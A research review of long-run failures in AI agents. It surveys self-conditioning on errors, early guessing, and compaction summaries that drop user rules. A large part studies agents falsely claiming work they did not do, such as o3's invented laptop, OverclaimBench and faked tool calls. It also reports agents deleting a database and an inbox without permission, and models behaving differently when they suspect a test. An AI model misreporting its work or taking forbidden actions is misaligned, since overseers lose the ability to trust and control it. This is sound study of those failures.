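Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. At 80 per cent accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors are independent, GPT-5 needed an accuracy of about 99.99 per cent per step and Gemini 99.81 per cent, so a difference of about 0.18 percentage points allowed a task 18 times as long.

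The experiment provides convincing evidence of cause because only the errors changed. It is less informative about real agents, which have many possible actions and can often see that something has gone wrong. Sinha and colleagues report the same effect in more realistic tests, including the household game ALFWorld. Albayaydh and colleagues describe studies in which coding agents in long conversations reread the same files and repeated tool calls that had already failed, though the length of the conversations could also have caused this behavior.

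Self-conditioning would also explain much of what happened in Vending-Bench. After Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written several times that the business was dead, its prompt was full of those statements. But o3-mini, a reasoning model, copied its own faulty way of calling tools for 1,300 messages. Reasoning may protect a model better against arithmetic errors than against repeating a faulty procedure.

### Holding on to an early guess

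An agent can also go wrong before it has all the facts. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces. One problem is to work out how long a boy will need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers one at a time.

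Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Fifteen models tried six kinds of task, such as writing code, querying a database and making tool calls, with ten attempts at each instruction. This produced more than 200,000 conversations.

The split version lowered performance by 39 per cent on average compared with the complete instruction. When the model received all the pieces at once as a list, it kept 95 per cent of its original performance, so splitting had not damaged the content. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two pieces were enough to cause problems.

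Laban and Hayashi also found that the score a model reached in its best tenth of attempts fell by 16 per cent, while the gap between its best and worst attempts more than doubled. The models could still do the tasks, but their success depended much more on luck, as in Vending-Bench.

They trace this to models answering too early. The model fills in missing details with assumptions, gives a full solution, and then builds on that solution when the real details arrive. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest, and their answers were about a third longer, which left room for more assumptions. Reasoning stopped self-conditioning in the running totals but did not help here, which suggests that these are different problems. The running totals give the model everything it needs in each turn, while here it has to realise that something is missing, and many models guess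 instead of asking.

Repeating the user's information recovered part of the loss.

| Average score, four kinds of task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces at once | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One at a time, with everything so far repeated in each turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One at a time, with everything repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

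Repeating all the pieces at the end worked best, but a scaffold usually can't identify the last message in advance. Even with this repetition, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than when it was given all the pieces at once from the start. The final message contained the same information in both cases, but the repeated version came after a conversation that included the model's own wrong attempts.

All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. The conversations were short, so the experiment shows how a run can go wrong near its start, but not what happens after hundreds of steps. Real users may be easier to work with than the simulated user, who revealed only one fact per message. But the simulated user always supplied every fact in the end, which real users often don't.

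### Rules that the agent has to discover

In Vending-Bench, nobody told the agents that goods might arrive after the morning of the delivery date, but they could have found out by checking the stock later. *OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests the ability to discover unstated rules, using four environments where agents can learn the rules only by trial and error.

In one, the agent has to switch on a set of lights, but under a hidden logical rule, touching one light can change others. In another, it supplies electricity from several sources and has to work out the cycles in wind and solar output from past shortfalls. The other two involve trading shares and installing software packages that conflict with one another. The standard version has 120 tasks, many of which require more than 100 steps, and a harder version requires more than 1,000 steps per task.

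Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best among the models, solving 44 per cent of the standard tasks, but people did far better. The researchers report substantial gaps in reasoning over long runs, active exploration and working out general rules from experience. An agent that forgets what it has tried will also explore badly, so the scores alone don't show whether the problem is poor exploration or lost memory.

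The finding adds a cause of failure that neither compounding errors nor a long prompt explains. An agent can carry out every step correctly for months while misunderstanding how its environment works, and it won't correct that misunderstanding unless some of its steps test it. Exploration was bound to matter in environments built around hidden rules, though, and it probably matters less in ordinary work.

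## Agents that report work they did not do, 2025–2026

In Vending-Bench, the o3-mini agent reported work it had not done when it kept announcing the next day without making the tool call needed to move to it. Such failures are harder to catch than malformed tool calls, and they matter more as agents take on longer jobs, because a user may read only the agent's final message.

### A laptop that did not exist

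Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tested a version of OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues describe the results in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). The model had no tools in these tests, so it could not run code. Human testers and language models held more than 1,000 conversations with it, and in 71 transcripts it claimed to have run code on a laptop of its own.

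When challenged, o3 often invented more details. One user asked for a random prime number, and o3 claimed to have checked its answer with a program. The number was divisible by 3. o3 then said it had generated a real prime but lost it through a clipboard glitch, and could not recover the number because it had already closed the program.

Chowdhury and colleagues proposed several causes. One is training that rewards answers graders like. A grader who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the model ran any code. Suppose the grader gives 1 point for a report of success that it believes, and deducts $L$ points for a false one that it catches, which happens with probability $d$. A false report then earns on average

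$$(1-d) - dL = 1 - d(1+L).$$

Training favours admitting failure only if an admission earns more than a false report does on average. If an undetected false report earns one point, and the grader catches a fifth of false reports and gives those zero points, an admission has to earn more than 0.8 points.

Another possible cause is the user's question. "Which program did you use to check this?" implies that the model used one, and a model trained to be helpful may name a program even if it used none.

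The remaining explanation concerns memory. OpenAI's reasoning models write out hidden reasoning before they answer, and the software removed this reasoning from the conversation before the next turn. That could have produced the false claim about the prime as follows:

1. The user asks for a large prime. In its reasoning, the model picks digits that look plausible and doesn't test them.
2. The model gives the number. The software keeps the answer and deletes the reasoning.
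3. The user asks how the model checked the number. The prompt now contains the number, but nothing to show that the model never checked it.
4. The model writes a plausible account of how someone would check a large prime, which usually involves running a program.

Here the model loses its record of how it got a number and then reports an action it did not take. To avoid inventing the action, it would have to report that it no longer has that record, which is another form of abstention.

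Chowdhury and colleagues did not test these causes separately. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI later blamed graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The memory explanation still needs a direct test, such as repeating the same conversations with the model's reasoning left in.

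### Does training in reasoning make it worse?

o3 was better at reasoning than earlier models, so some researchers suspected the reasoning itself. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested this with requests that a model can't fulfil. They chose 296 tools and wrote two requests for each. In one, the user names the tool, as in "Please use the `get_restaurant_address` tool", but the model has no tools at all. In the other, the user describes a task that needs the tool, and the model has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response is to admit that the necessary tool is missing. A language model judged whether the model instead invented a tool, often along with its output, or used the irrelevant one.

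In the main experiment, Yin and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to complete tasks with tools. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Only one copy had to write out its reasoning before each tool call, and they then tried two remedies on that copy. The last column shows how well each version did on ordinary tool tasks.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucinated with no tool (%) | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool (%) | Score on tool tasks |
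|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| With reasoning, told not to use tools it lacks | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| With reasoning, then trained to prefer honest answers | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

Reasoning had a far larger effect than the rest of the training. The model's ability to follow instructions barely changed, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the higher hallucination rates. Training on school mathematics, without any tools, also raised them.

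However, the copy that reasoned also learned the tool tasks much better. Its higher rate may partly reflect how well it learned to use tools, regardless of the training method. A fairer comparison would test the two copies when their scores on tool tasks are equal.

The effect was also much smaller in some newer models. Qwen3-8B lets the user turn reasoning on or off. With no tools available, turning it on raised the hallucination rate from 4.1 to 5.4 per cent, about four more requests out of 296. With an irrelevant tool available, the rate rose from 36.2 to 56.8 per cent. Reasoning can make invented tool use more common, but some reasoning models rarely invent a tool when they have none. Each request took only one step, so the test doesn't show what happens in longer tasks.

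### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an app with an agent made by Replit, a coding platform. He had told the agent to make no changes without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable.

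Lemkin accused the agent of covering up the deletion by making up reports and user data, according to SFist (2025). The agent also told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible, but Lemkin said in posts reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback worked.

The agent's false claim about the rollback looks more like a guess about how Replit's system worked than part of the cover-up, although many accounts treat it as the latter. By claiming to have destroyed every version, the agent reported more damage than it had done, which someone trying to hide a mistake would hardly do.

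The agent's confession calls for similar caution. It wrote that it had "panicked" and had made a "catastrophic failure of judgment", and news reports repeated both phrases. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin had asked it, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?", which already stated most of what the agent then admitted. Replit independently confirmed the deletion, but the only evidence of panic is the statement of an agent that had just been wrong about the rollback.

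### How often agents claim success falsely

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for false reports in 9,876 runs of the customer-service test τ²-bench by eight families of models. In 1,730 of these runs, the agent failed because the final database was wrong. Software searched the agent's last message in each failed run for claims of success, such as "has been processed" or "all set", and for admissions, such as "I cannot". A run counted as a false success if the software found a claim of success and no admission. People checked 200 runs and agreed with the software on 91.5 per cent of them.

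By this count, 616 runs were false successes, or 36 per cent of the failures and 6 per cent of all runs. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action must have worked instead of checking. Nearly half of the failures in the airline and shop tasks were false successes, compared with only 3 per cent in the telephone tasks, where the simulated customer can look at the phone and notice that it still doesn't work. Advani suggests that this check discourages false claims, though the telephone tasks also differ in other ways.

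Under this measure, a run fails if any part of the database is wrong. An agent that issued a refund but also changed the wrong seat could truthfully write that the refund "has been processed", and the run would still count as a false success. Some of the 616 cases may therefore involve incomplete work rather than claims about actions that never happened.

Smyth and colleagues avoided this problem by checking a claim that can be verified directly from the transcript. In their test, OverclaimBench, agents are asked to review folders of files, such as a company's payment software or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to report how they scoped the review. All the files fit in the models' context windows. Software counts a file as touched if even one line unique to it appeared in the results of the agent's tool calls. A language model then compares the agent's report with the list of untouched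 files.

| Share of runs (%) | Touched every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a complete review falsely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All twelve models | 32 | 13 | 19 | 36 |

In 80.4 per cent of the runs that missed at least one file, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of these defects, while agents that touched every file missed 32 per cent.

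These are recent models, so the problem did not end with o3. But the rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the reviews long and tedious because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

Agents also misreport their work in real coding sessions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 agent reports from developers' conversations against the record of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent. It also examined a separate set of claims that agents had retracted when users objected. Of those that could be classified, 69 per cent overstated what the work had achieved. Usually the agent had done some real work. One agent merged some code, passed 225 tests and wrote "Done", but it had uploaded the code to the wrong place.

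*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) found that only 0.1 per cent of 3,120 conversations in a simulated bank contained an explicit claim to have completed an action that the agent had not taken. Other mismatches between what the model said and what it did arose from the order in which it wrote. In one scaffold, it wrote a list of actions and then a message to the customer in a single reply. Sometimes it corrected a date calculation halfway through the message, after it had already listed the withdrawal.

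| | What counts as a false report | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Advani | The agent claims success in a failed customer-service run | 6% of all runs |
| Smyth and colleagues | The agent claims a complete review but has missed a file | 36% of all runs |
| Yang and colleagues | The report contains a false or unsupported claim about the work | 37% of reports |
| *The Harness Is the Model* | The agent claims a banking action that it did not take | 0.1% of conversations |

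The rates differ so widely mainly because the studies count different things. A bank transfer is a single action, whereas "I reviewed everything" covers dozens of small actions, and an agent can easily skip a few.

### What the model makers report

AI companies publish a system card describing the tests and risks of each major model, and these cards now cover false reports. Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the cards for its Claude 5 models and acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on claims from subagents (helper agents that it directs) without verifying them, according to Smyth and colleagues. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work.

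The companies also report progress. Notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 4a*, describe dramatic reductions in misleading claims about the model's own actions. According to the same notes, the model privately considered that it might be under test in about 29 per cent of the test transcripts. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, the improvement in normal use could be smaller than the measured one.

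OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar warning. Six days after publication, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not prove the model is reliable in other settings.

A company's figures for successive models can show whether its training is working, but they can't be compared with results from OverclaimBench, which uses different tasks and a different definition. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models after it had begun to reward admissions of failure, yet 93.6 per cent of the models' incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. That training used impossible tasks, whereas the reviews were possible but tedious, so it may not have changed how the models reported on them.

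### Lies, confabulations or habits

In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, the blogger thezvi calls o3's false claims lies. Others object that lying requires knowing that a claim is false. They say the model is confabulating, or filling a gap with something plausible without registering that it is false.

Smyth and colleagues explain the false reports as learned behaviour, without assuming that the model intends to deceive. Perhaps graders could not tell finished work from a convincing claim to have finished, so training rewarded both. Or perhaps the training tasks were so easy that models always did what they reported, and training never showed the difference between finishing a job and saying it was finished. That difference would then appear only when the work became tedious.

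Anthropic defines lying in its honesty research as generating statements that the model believes to be false, so researchers need evidence of what the model believed to show that a report is a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by comparing a model's statements under pressure with its stated beliefs. Larger models were more accurate on this test but no more honest.

The same method could work for agents. Researchers could copy a run just before the final report and ask the model, in neutral words, which files it had opened. If it listed them correctly but then falsely claimed in its report to have read everything, the correct information was available to it. This would not prove that the model used that information when it wrote the report. A model can recognise an error when asked about it, as GPT-4 often did in Zhang and colleagues' tests, without having used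 that knowledge when it made the error.

Evidence from inside the model could help detect false reports of work. According to *Section 4a*, Anthropic found internal signs of concealment in Mythos Preview while it was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning showed none. That is a reason not to rely on the written reasoning alone. But breaking a rule is different from overstating a file review, and the same signs may not appear in both.

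If lost memory causes the false reports, they should disappear when the model has the complete record. Lost memory remains a plausible explanation for o3's claim about a laptop, but it can't be the main cause in OverclaimBench, where the files fit in the context window and the agents still claimed to have read files they had never opened. Some of these reports may be honest mistakes, because agents can overlook parts of a long record even when it is in their prompts.

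If the agents' reports reflect a learned habit, different rewards should produce different reports. A good test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, with one copy graded only on its final report and the other graded on both its report and its transcript. Smyth and colleagues did not run such an experiment. For now, a learned habit is the best explanation for the file reviews, because nobody pressed the agents to lie and the record was available. There is not enough evidence to call those reports lies.

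### Checking the result instead of the report

Users can protect themselves without settling this dispute, because the scaffold can check what changed before it passes on the agent's message. In the airline example, when the agent writes "I have refunded your ticket", the scaffold could look for a refund in the payment records. If there is none, it could block the message and tell the agent why.

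Asking another language model to judge the conversation is a poor substitute. Advani tried five judges with several prompts and measured how well they ranked false successes above real ones. None scored above 0.65, where chance is 0.5, even with the full task description. The judges tended to rate a run as successful when its closing message was confident. A simple program trained on the words in the transcripts scored about 0.83. When each method flagged one run in ten for human review, the program found 72 per cent of the false successes and the best judge found 13 per cent. But half of the program's flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when trained on airline tasks and tested on shop tasks, or the other way round.

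Checking the state works only if the action changes it, and reading a file usually doesn't. To verify a file review, the software has to check the tool calls instead. A state check also misses rules the agent broke on the way to a correct result. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found such violations in 27 to 78 per cent of the runs that τ-bench had counted as successes.

The check also has to test what the agent claimed. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" when the service was healthy but still running the old version. Checking only whether the service worked would have confirmed the false report. The software also needed to compare the running version number with that of the fix.

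Yang and colleagues' program, FaithDetector, breaks a report into separate claims and has GPT-6 Astra compare each one with the record. It found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 60 per cent. FaithDetector's results are much more encouraging than Advani's, probably because the model is newer and checks specific claims instead of giving one verdict on the whole run. The researchers also wrote the program's categories and the answers they scored it against, which may have raised its scores.

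FaithDetector can also be too strict about evidence. In one case, it flagged an agent's report that an installation command had created a certain file, because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards. But the file had been missing before the command ran, and the command, which normally creates that file, had succeeded.

All of these checks depend on a record that the agent can't alter. Smyth and colleagues report that, after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, METR found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The scaffold therefore has to log each call itself, somewhere the agent can't access.

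## Summaries that drop the user's instructions, 2026

In 2026 several groups of researchers found that the summaries that replace an agent's history during compaction usually keep the task but often omit the user's instructions on how to do it. The agent then continues without a rule it had been following.

### How compaction works

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes compaction in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold for coding agents. Most other scaffolds handle compaction similarly.

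1. Trigger. After each of the model's turns, the scaffold compares the number of tokens used with a threshold. Most scaffolds set it at 90 to 95 per cent of the context window.
2. Summary. The scaffold sends the model the history with a fixed prompt. OpenCode's prompt asks what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing, what comes next and why it made important technical decisions. It also asks for "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist".
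3. Copying. The scaffold keeps some text word for word. In OpenCode this is the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions at the start of every query. Some scaffolds also keep the latest turns or the files in use. The user's first message, which often contains the rules for the task, usually has no such protection.
4. Restart. The scaffold opens a new context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. The next compaction then summarises a history that begins with this summary.

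Anthropic's default summary prompt covers the state of the work, next steps and lessons learned, but not constraints. The prompt in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, has a separate section for them.

The full transcript usually stays on disk, but the agent works from the summary because rereading everything is expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop et al., 2026) gives the example of a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history. Writing a fresh 100,000-token summary for each new question would cost $13 with Claude Fable 5 and take about 26 minutes.

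### A deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave OpenClaw access to her email and told it to "confirm before acting". It had handled a test inbox well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. This time it started deleting messages. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot showing a command to bin everything older than 15 February that was not on a "keep list".

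Gizmodo reported that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says it deleted a huge chunk of the inbox, and attributes this to compaction having dropped her instruction. The reports rely on Yue's own account, which is better evidence for the deletion than for its cause.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could cause such a failure. They asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to suggest emails to delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to". Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold compacted it with OpenClaw's summary prompt. The researchers then sent a scripted message telling the agent to continue, without authorising any deletion.

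The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of them. In 75 sessions the summary had lost the instruction, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, or 37 per cent. In the 25 sessions where the instruction survived, it did so twice. (The sessions combine 20 random seeds with five wordings of the message to continue, so they are not 100 independent trials.)

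Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Deletions may have continued because a summary can also misstate the task. One summary dropped the instruction and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions.

### What a short summary cannot hold

Some loss is unavoidable, because the model writes the summary before anyone knows what the next question will be. Tirmazi and colleagues describe compaction with two functions. The first, $C$, turns a history $X$ into a summary $C(X)$ of at most $B$ bits. The second produces an answer from the summary and a later question $q$:

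$$\text{answer} = I(C(X),\, q)$$

The question appears only in the second function, which no longer has access to $X$.

Suppose a customer asks the airline agent for a refund and tells it to check with her before changing anything. In a second conversation, she asks for the same refund but tells it to go ahead without checking. Both conversations produce the summary "Customer wants a refund on an economy ticket. Reservation found. Next: resolve the refund." The agent must then judge whether it may cancel the booking without asking. The right answer is no in the first conversation and yes in the second, but the agent sees the same text in both. If it answers yes with probability $p$, it is wrong with probability $p$ in the first and $1-p$ in the second, an average of one half. A more capable model would do no better, because the summary omits the customer's instruction about checking.

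A counting argument shows that such pairs must exist when the summary is short enough. If a customer could have given any combination of $n$ instructions, there are $2^n$ possible sets of instructions. A summary of $B$ bits can take only $2^B$ forms, so if $B < n$, at least two sets share a summary. With three instructions and two bits, for example, eight sets share four summaries. Two sets with the same summary differ in at least one instruction, and an agent that sees only the summary will answer a question about that instruction wrongly in one of the two cases.

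Tirmazi and colleagues prove a general version. The smallest summary that answers a given family of questions within a given error rate is as long as the shortest message in a well-studied problem called one-way communication. In that problem Alice knows the history, Bob knows the question, and Alice may send Bob a single message. Known results about such messages therefore apply to compaction too. If an agent has recorded $N$ software packages out of $|U|$ possible ones, and must later be able to say whether any given package was among them, its summary needs at least

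$$\log_2 \binom{|U|}{N} \geq N \log_2 \frac{|U|}{N}$$

bits. When there are far more possible packages than recorded ones, this is about as long as the list itself.

They also tested Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. The history held 15,000 web addresses, and they told the model in the summary prompt that later questions would only ask whether a given address was on the list. The model wrote summaries of about 1,800 characters, which mostly described the kinds of address on the list. Using these summaries, it answered wrongly 51 to 56 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 2 per cent when the full list was in the prompt. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for recording which items belong to a set, would have been wrong about a third of the time at the same length, so most but not all of the failure was unavoidable for a summary that short.

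The theorem does not explain why summaries drop instructions, though. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the model left out an instruction like "check with me before changing anything" even though it takes only about ten tokens and the summaries ran to several hundred.

### Unchanged scores, missing rules

Salle and colleagues studied how compaction affects both an agent's work and the rules it has been given. They kept the scaffold fixed and ran four models on parts of three long tests. In PaperBench, the agent writes the code needed to reproduce a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program that it can run without seeing the source code. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours to improve a small language model through further training. They ran each combination of task and settings twice.

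The first experiment varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rarely reached the threshold, so its results reveal little about compaction, and the PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support a conclusion. For the million-token models, the thresholds were only 16 to 38 per cent of the window, so the experiment didn't test compaction when the window was nearly full.

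They then compared five methods at the 160,000-token threshold:

- The model summarises its own history, as in the steps above.
- The scaffold also clears old tool results as the run goes on.
- The scaffold saves the full history to a file before the summary, and the agent can open the file later.
- The scaffold removes the model's earlier reasoning before the summary.
- A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the summary.

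None of the alternatives clearly beat the first method. Even the saved file, which in principle loses nothing, did not help, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower with it on PaperBench. Removing the reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43, and so did using Haiku's summaries, but neither change hurt Opus 4.6. A cheaper method that works for one model may therefore not work for another.

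The summaries preserved the rules much less reliably than the scores. The ProgramBench prompt forbids copying the original program, using the internet, and submitting work that derives from or wraps the original. These rules appear only in the user's first message. A judge model checked each summary for all three rules, and its verdicts closely matched a human's labels on 110 summaries.

| | Compactions per run, 160,000-token threshold | Compactions per run, 380,000-token threshold | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all 3 |
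|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.7 | 0.8 | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 2.0 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0% |

On average, the first summary of a run lacked 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth lacked 1.93 and the thirtieth lacked 2.65. Each summary builds on the one before, and nothing restores a dropped rule. But the rise probably also reflects a change in which models are being averaged. Opus 4.6 seldom reached a tenth summary, so the later figures come mostly from the two GPT models, which dropped more rules from the start.

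Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to where the information is stored. An agent that has forgotten its progress can reopen its files, and the goal in these tests never changes, but the rules exist only in the context. Losing the rules did not visibly cause cheating, however, since the agents that broke them had started before the first compaction.

The researchers studied 44 recorded sessions between developers and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to see what happens when a user keeps giving instructions. A model extracted 269 instructions that were still in force when compaction occurred, and a judge checked whether each one appeared in the summary.

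| Kind of instruction | Missing from the summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work, such as pausing for review between phases | 35.9% |
| What not to do or change | 36.8% |
| All 269 instructions | 19% |

Summaries dropped instructions about conduct roughly six times as often as they dropped product specifications. A second judge from another model family put the overall loss at 24.5 per cent, so the exact figures depend on the judge.

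Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, and so may leave out a rule against touching a certain file because it can continue without it. The summaries kept the specifications even though these could often be recovered from the code, so this explanation fits the pattern better than the idea that models drop whatever they can look up again.

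### From a missing rule to a forbidden action

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often agents break a rule after losing it. Each of the nine simulated tasks begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Routine work follows until the history is long enough to compact. The user then asks for something the rule forbids, and software checks whether the resulting tool call breaks the rule, for example by reading the recipient's address.

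Chen ran seven models through 1,323 episodes, with 27 for each model in each of seven conditions. Four of the conditions matter here.

| Condition | Episodes with a forbidden action |
|---|---|
| The agent never received the rule | 47% |
| The full history, including the rule, was in the prompt | 0% |
| The scaffold had compacted the history | 30% |
| The scaffold had compacted the history but kept the rule separately | 0% |

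With no rule, the agents took the forbidden action less than half the time (first row), so a rate of 30 per cent after compaction means that compaction undid much of the rule's effect. Violation rates after compaction ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

Five tasks used company rules that no model could guess, such as a $100 spending limit. The other four used safety norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for the company rules but by only 6 for the safety norms. A test that covers only safety norms would miss most of this increase.

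Two experiments suggest that the missing rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, so length alone did not cause them. When Chen gave the model a summary without the rule, it took the forbidden action 60 per cent of the time, and when he put the rule back into the same summary, the rate fell to zero.

He then had one model write the summary and another act on it, using three models and the five company rules. Each figure below comes from 15 episodes.

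| Forbidden actions (%) | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek writes the summary** | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| **GLM writes the summary** | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| **Claude writes the summary** | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM looked safe when it worked from its own summaries, but broke the rules in about half the episodes when it worked from another model's. Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the model that writes the summary is well supported, but Chen goes too far in concluding that they don't depend on the model that acts. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate ranged from 33 to 93 per cent depending on which model acted, since some models are more cautious than others when they aren't given a rule.

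GLM's good record depended on the set-up. When Chen ran the model with the summary function of LangMem, a software library for agent memory, it broke the rule in 14 of 20 runs.

### Why the survival rates differ

Wang and colleagues report that 17 per cent of user constraints survived compaction, compared with 81 per cent in the Claude Code sessions. Most of the gap has identifiable causes.

| | Instructions | Summary written by | Share kept |
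|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Added to recorded conversations | Open models | 9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Added to recorded conversations | GPT-5.4 mini | 50% |
| Wang and colleagues | Already present in coding tasks | Open models | 21–29% |
| Chen | Rules in simulated office tasks | Several models | 23% in 15 words, 88% in 300 words |
| Salle and colleagues | Three ProgramBench rules, first summary | Claude Opus 4.6 and two GPT models | 69% |
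| Salle and colleagues | Real coding sessions | Claude Code | 81% |

The 17 per cent is an average over very different methods. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 constraints, added each to 50 long histories of three kinds (chat, tool use and web research), and compared eight ways of shortening them. Two methods that don't summarise, one keeping only the last five turns and the other deleting individual tokens, lost practically every constraint. The four methods that used open models kept 9 per cent of constraints on average, and the two that used GPT-5.4 mini kept 50 per cent. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 mini's results ranged from 7 per cent on chats to 98 per cent on research tasks.

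Summary length also affects how many constraints are kept. In these tests, compaction cut a 100,000-token history to roughly 550 tokens, an average reduction by a factor of 182. The summaries hardly grew with the history, so a longer history left less room for each part of it. On tool-use tasks, the better set-ups kept about 90 per cent of constraints when the history was only 10,000 tokens. Chen saw the same effect when he lowered the word limit.

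The simulated histories were also harder than most real ones. Each chat history combined about 128 separate conversations on related topics, with the constraint in the first message. Although the constraint began with "For the rest of this session", a model writing a summary could easily treat it as part of a finished conversation. One of the open models kept none of the constraints in chats. In tool-use histories, it kept 36 per cent of constraints from the first user message, 57 per cent from the middle and 80 per cent from the last message. A rule that a user states at the start, as most people would, is therefore the most likely to be lost.

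Finally, the studies count different things. More than a third of the instructions in the Claude Code sessions specified what to build, which Wang and colleagues would treat as the task itself. It is fairer to compare only the instructions on how to work and what to leave alone, and about 64 per cent of those survived. That is still far more than 17 per cent, and the models and the more coherent sessions probably explain much of the remaining gap. But a stronger model can still lose instructions, as GPT-5.3-Codex did with nearly all of the ProgramBench rules.

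### Keeping the rules out of the summary

OpenCode's summary prompt already asks for the user's rules. Wang and colleagues tried a more explicit request to preserve every rule with its conditions and details. On the chat histories, this raised the share of rules kept from 1 to 25 per cent with one model and from 3 to 38 per cent with another.

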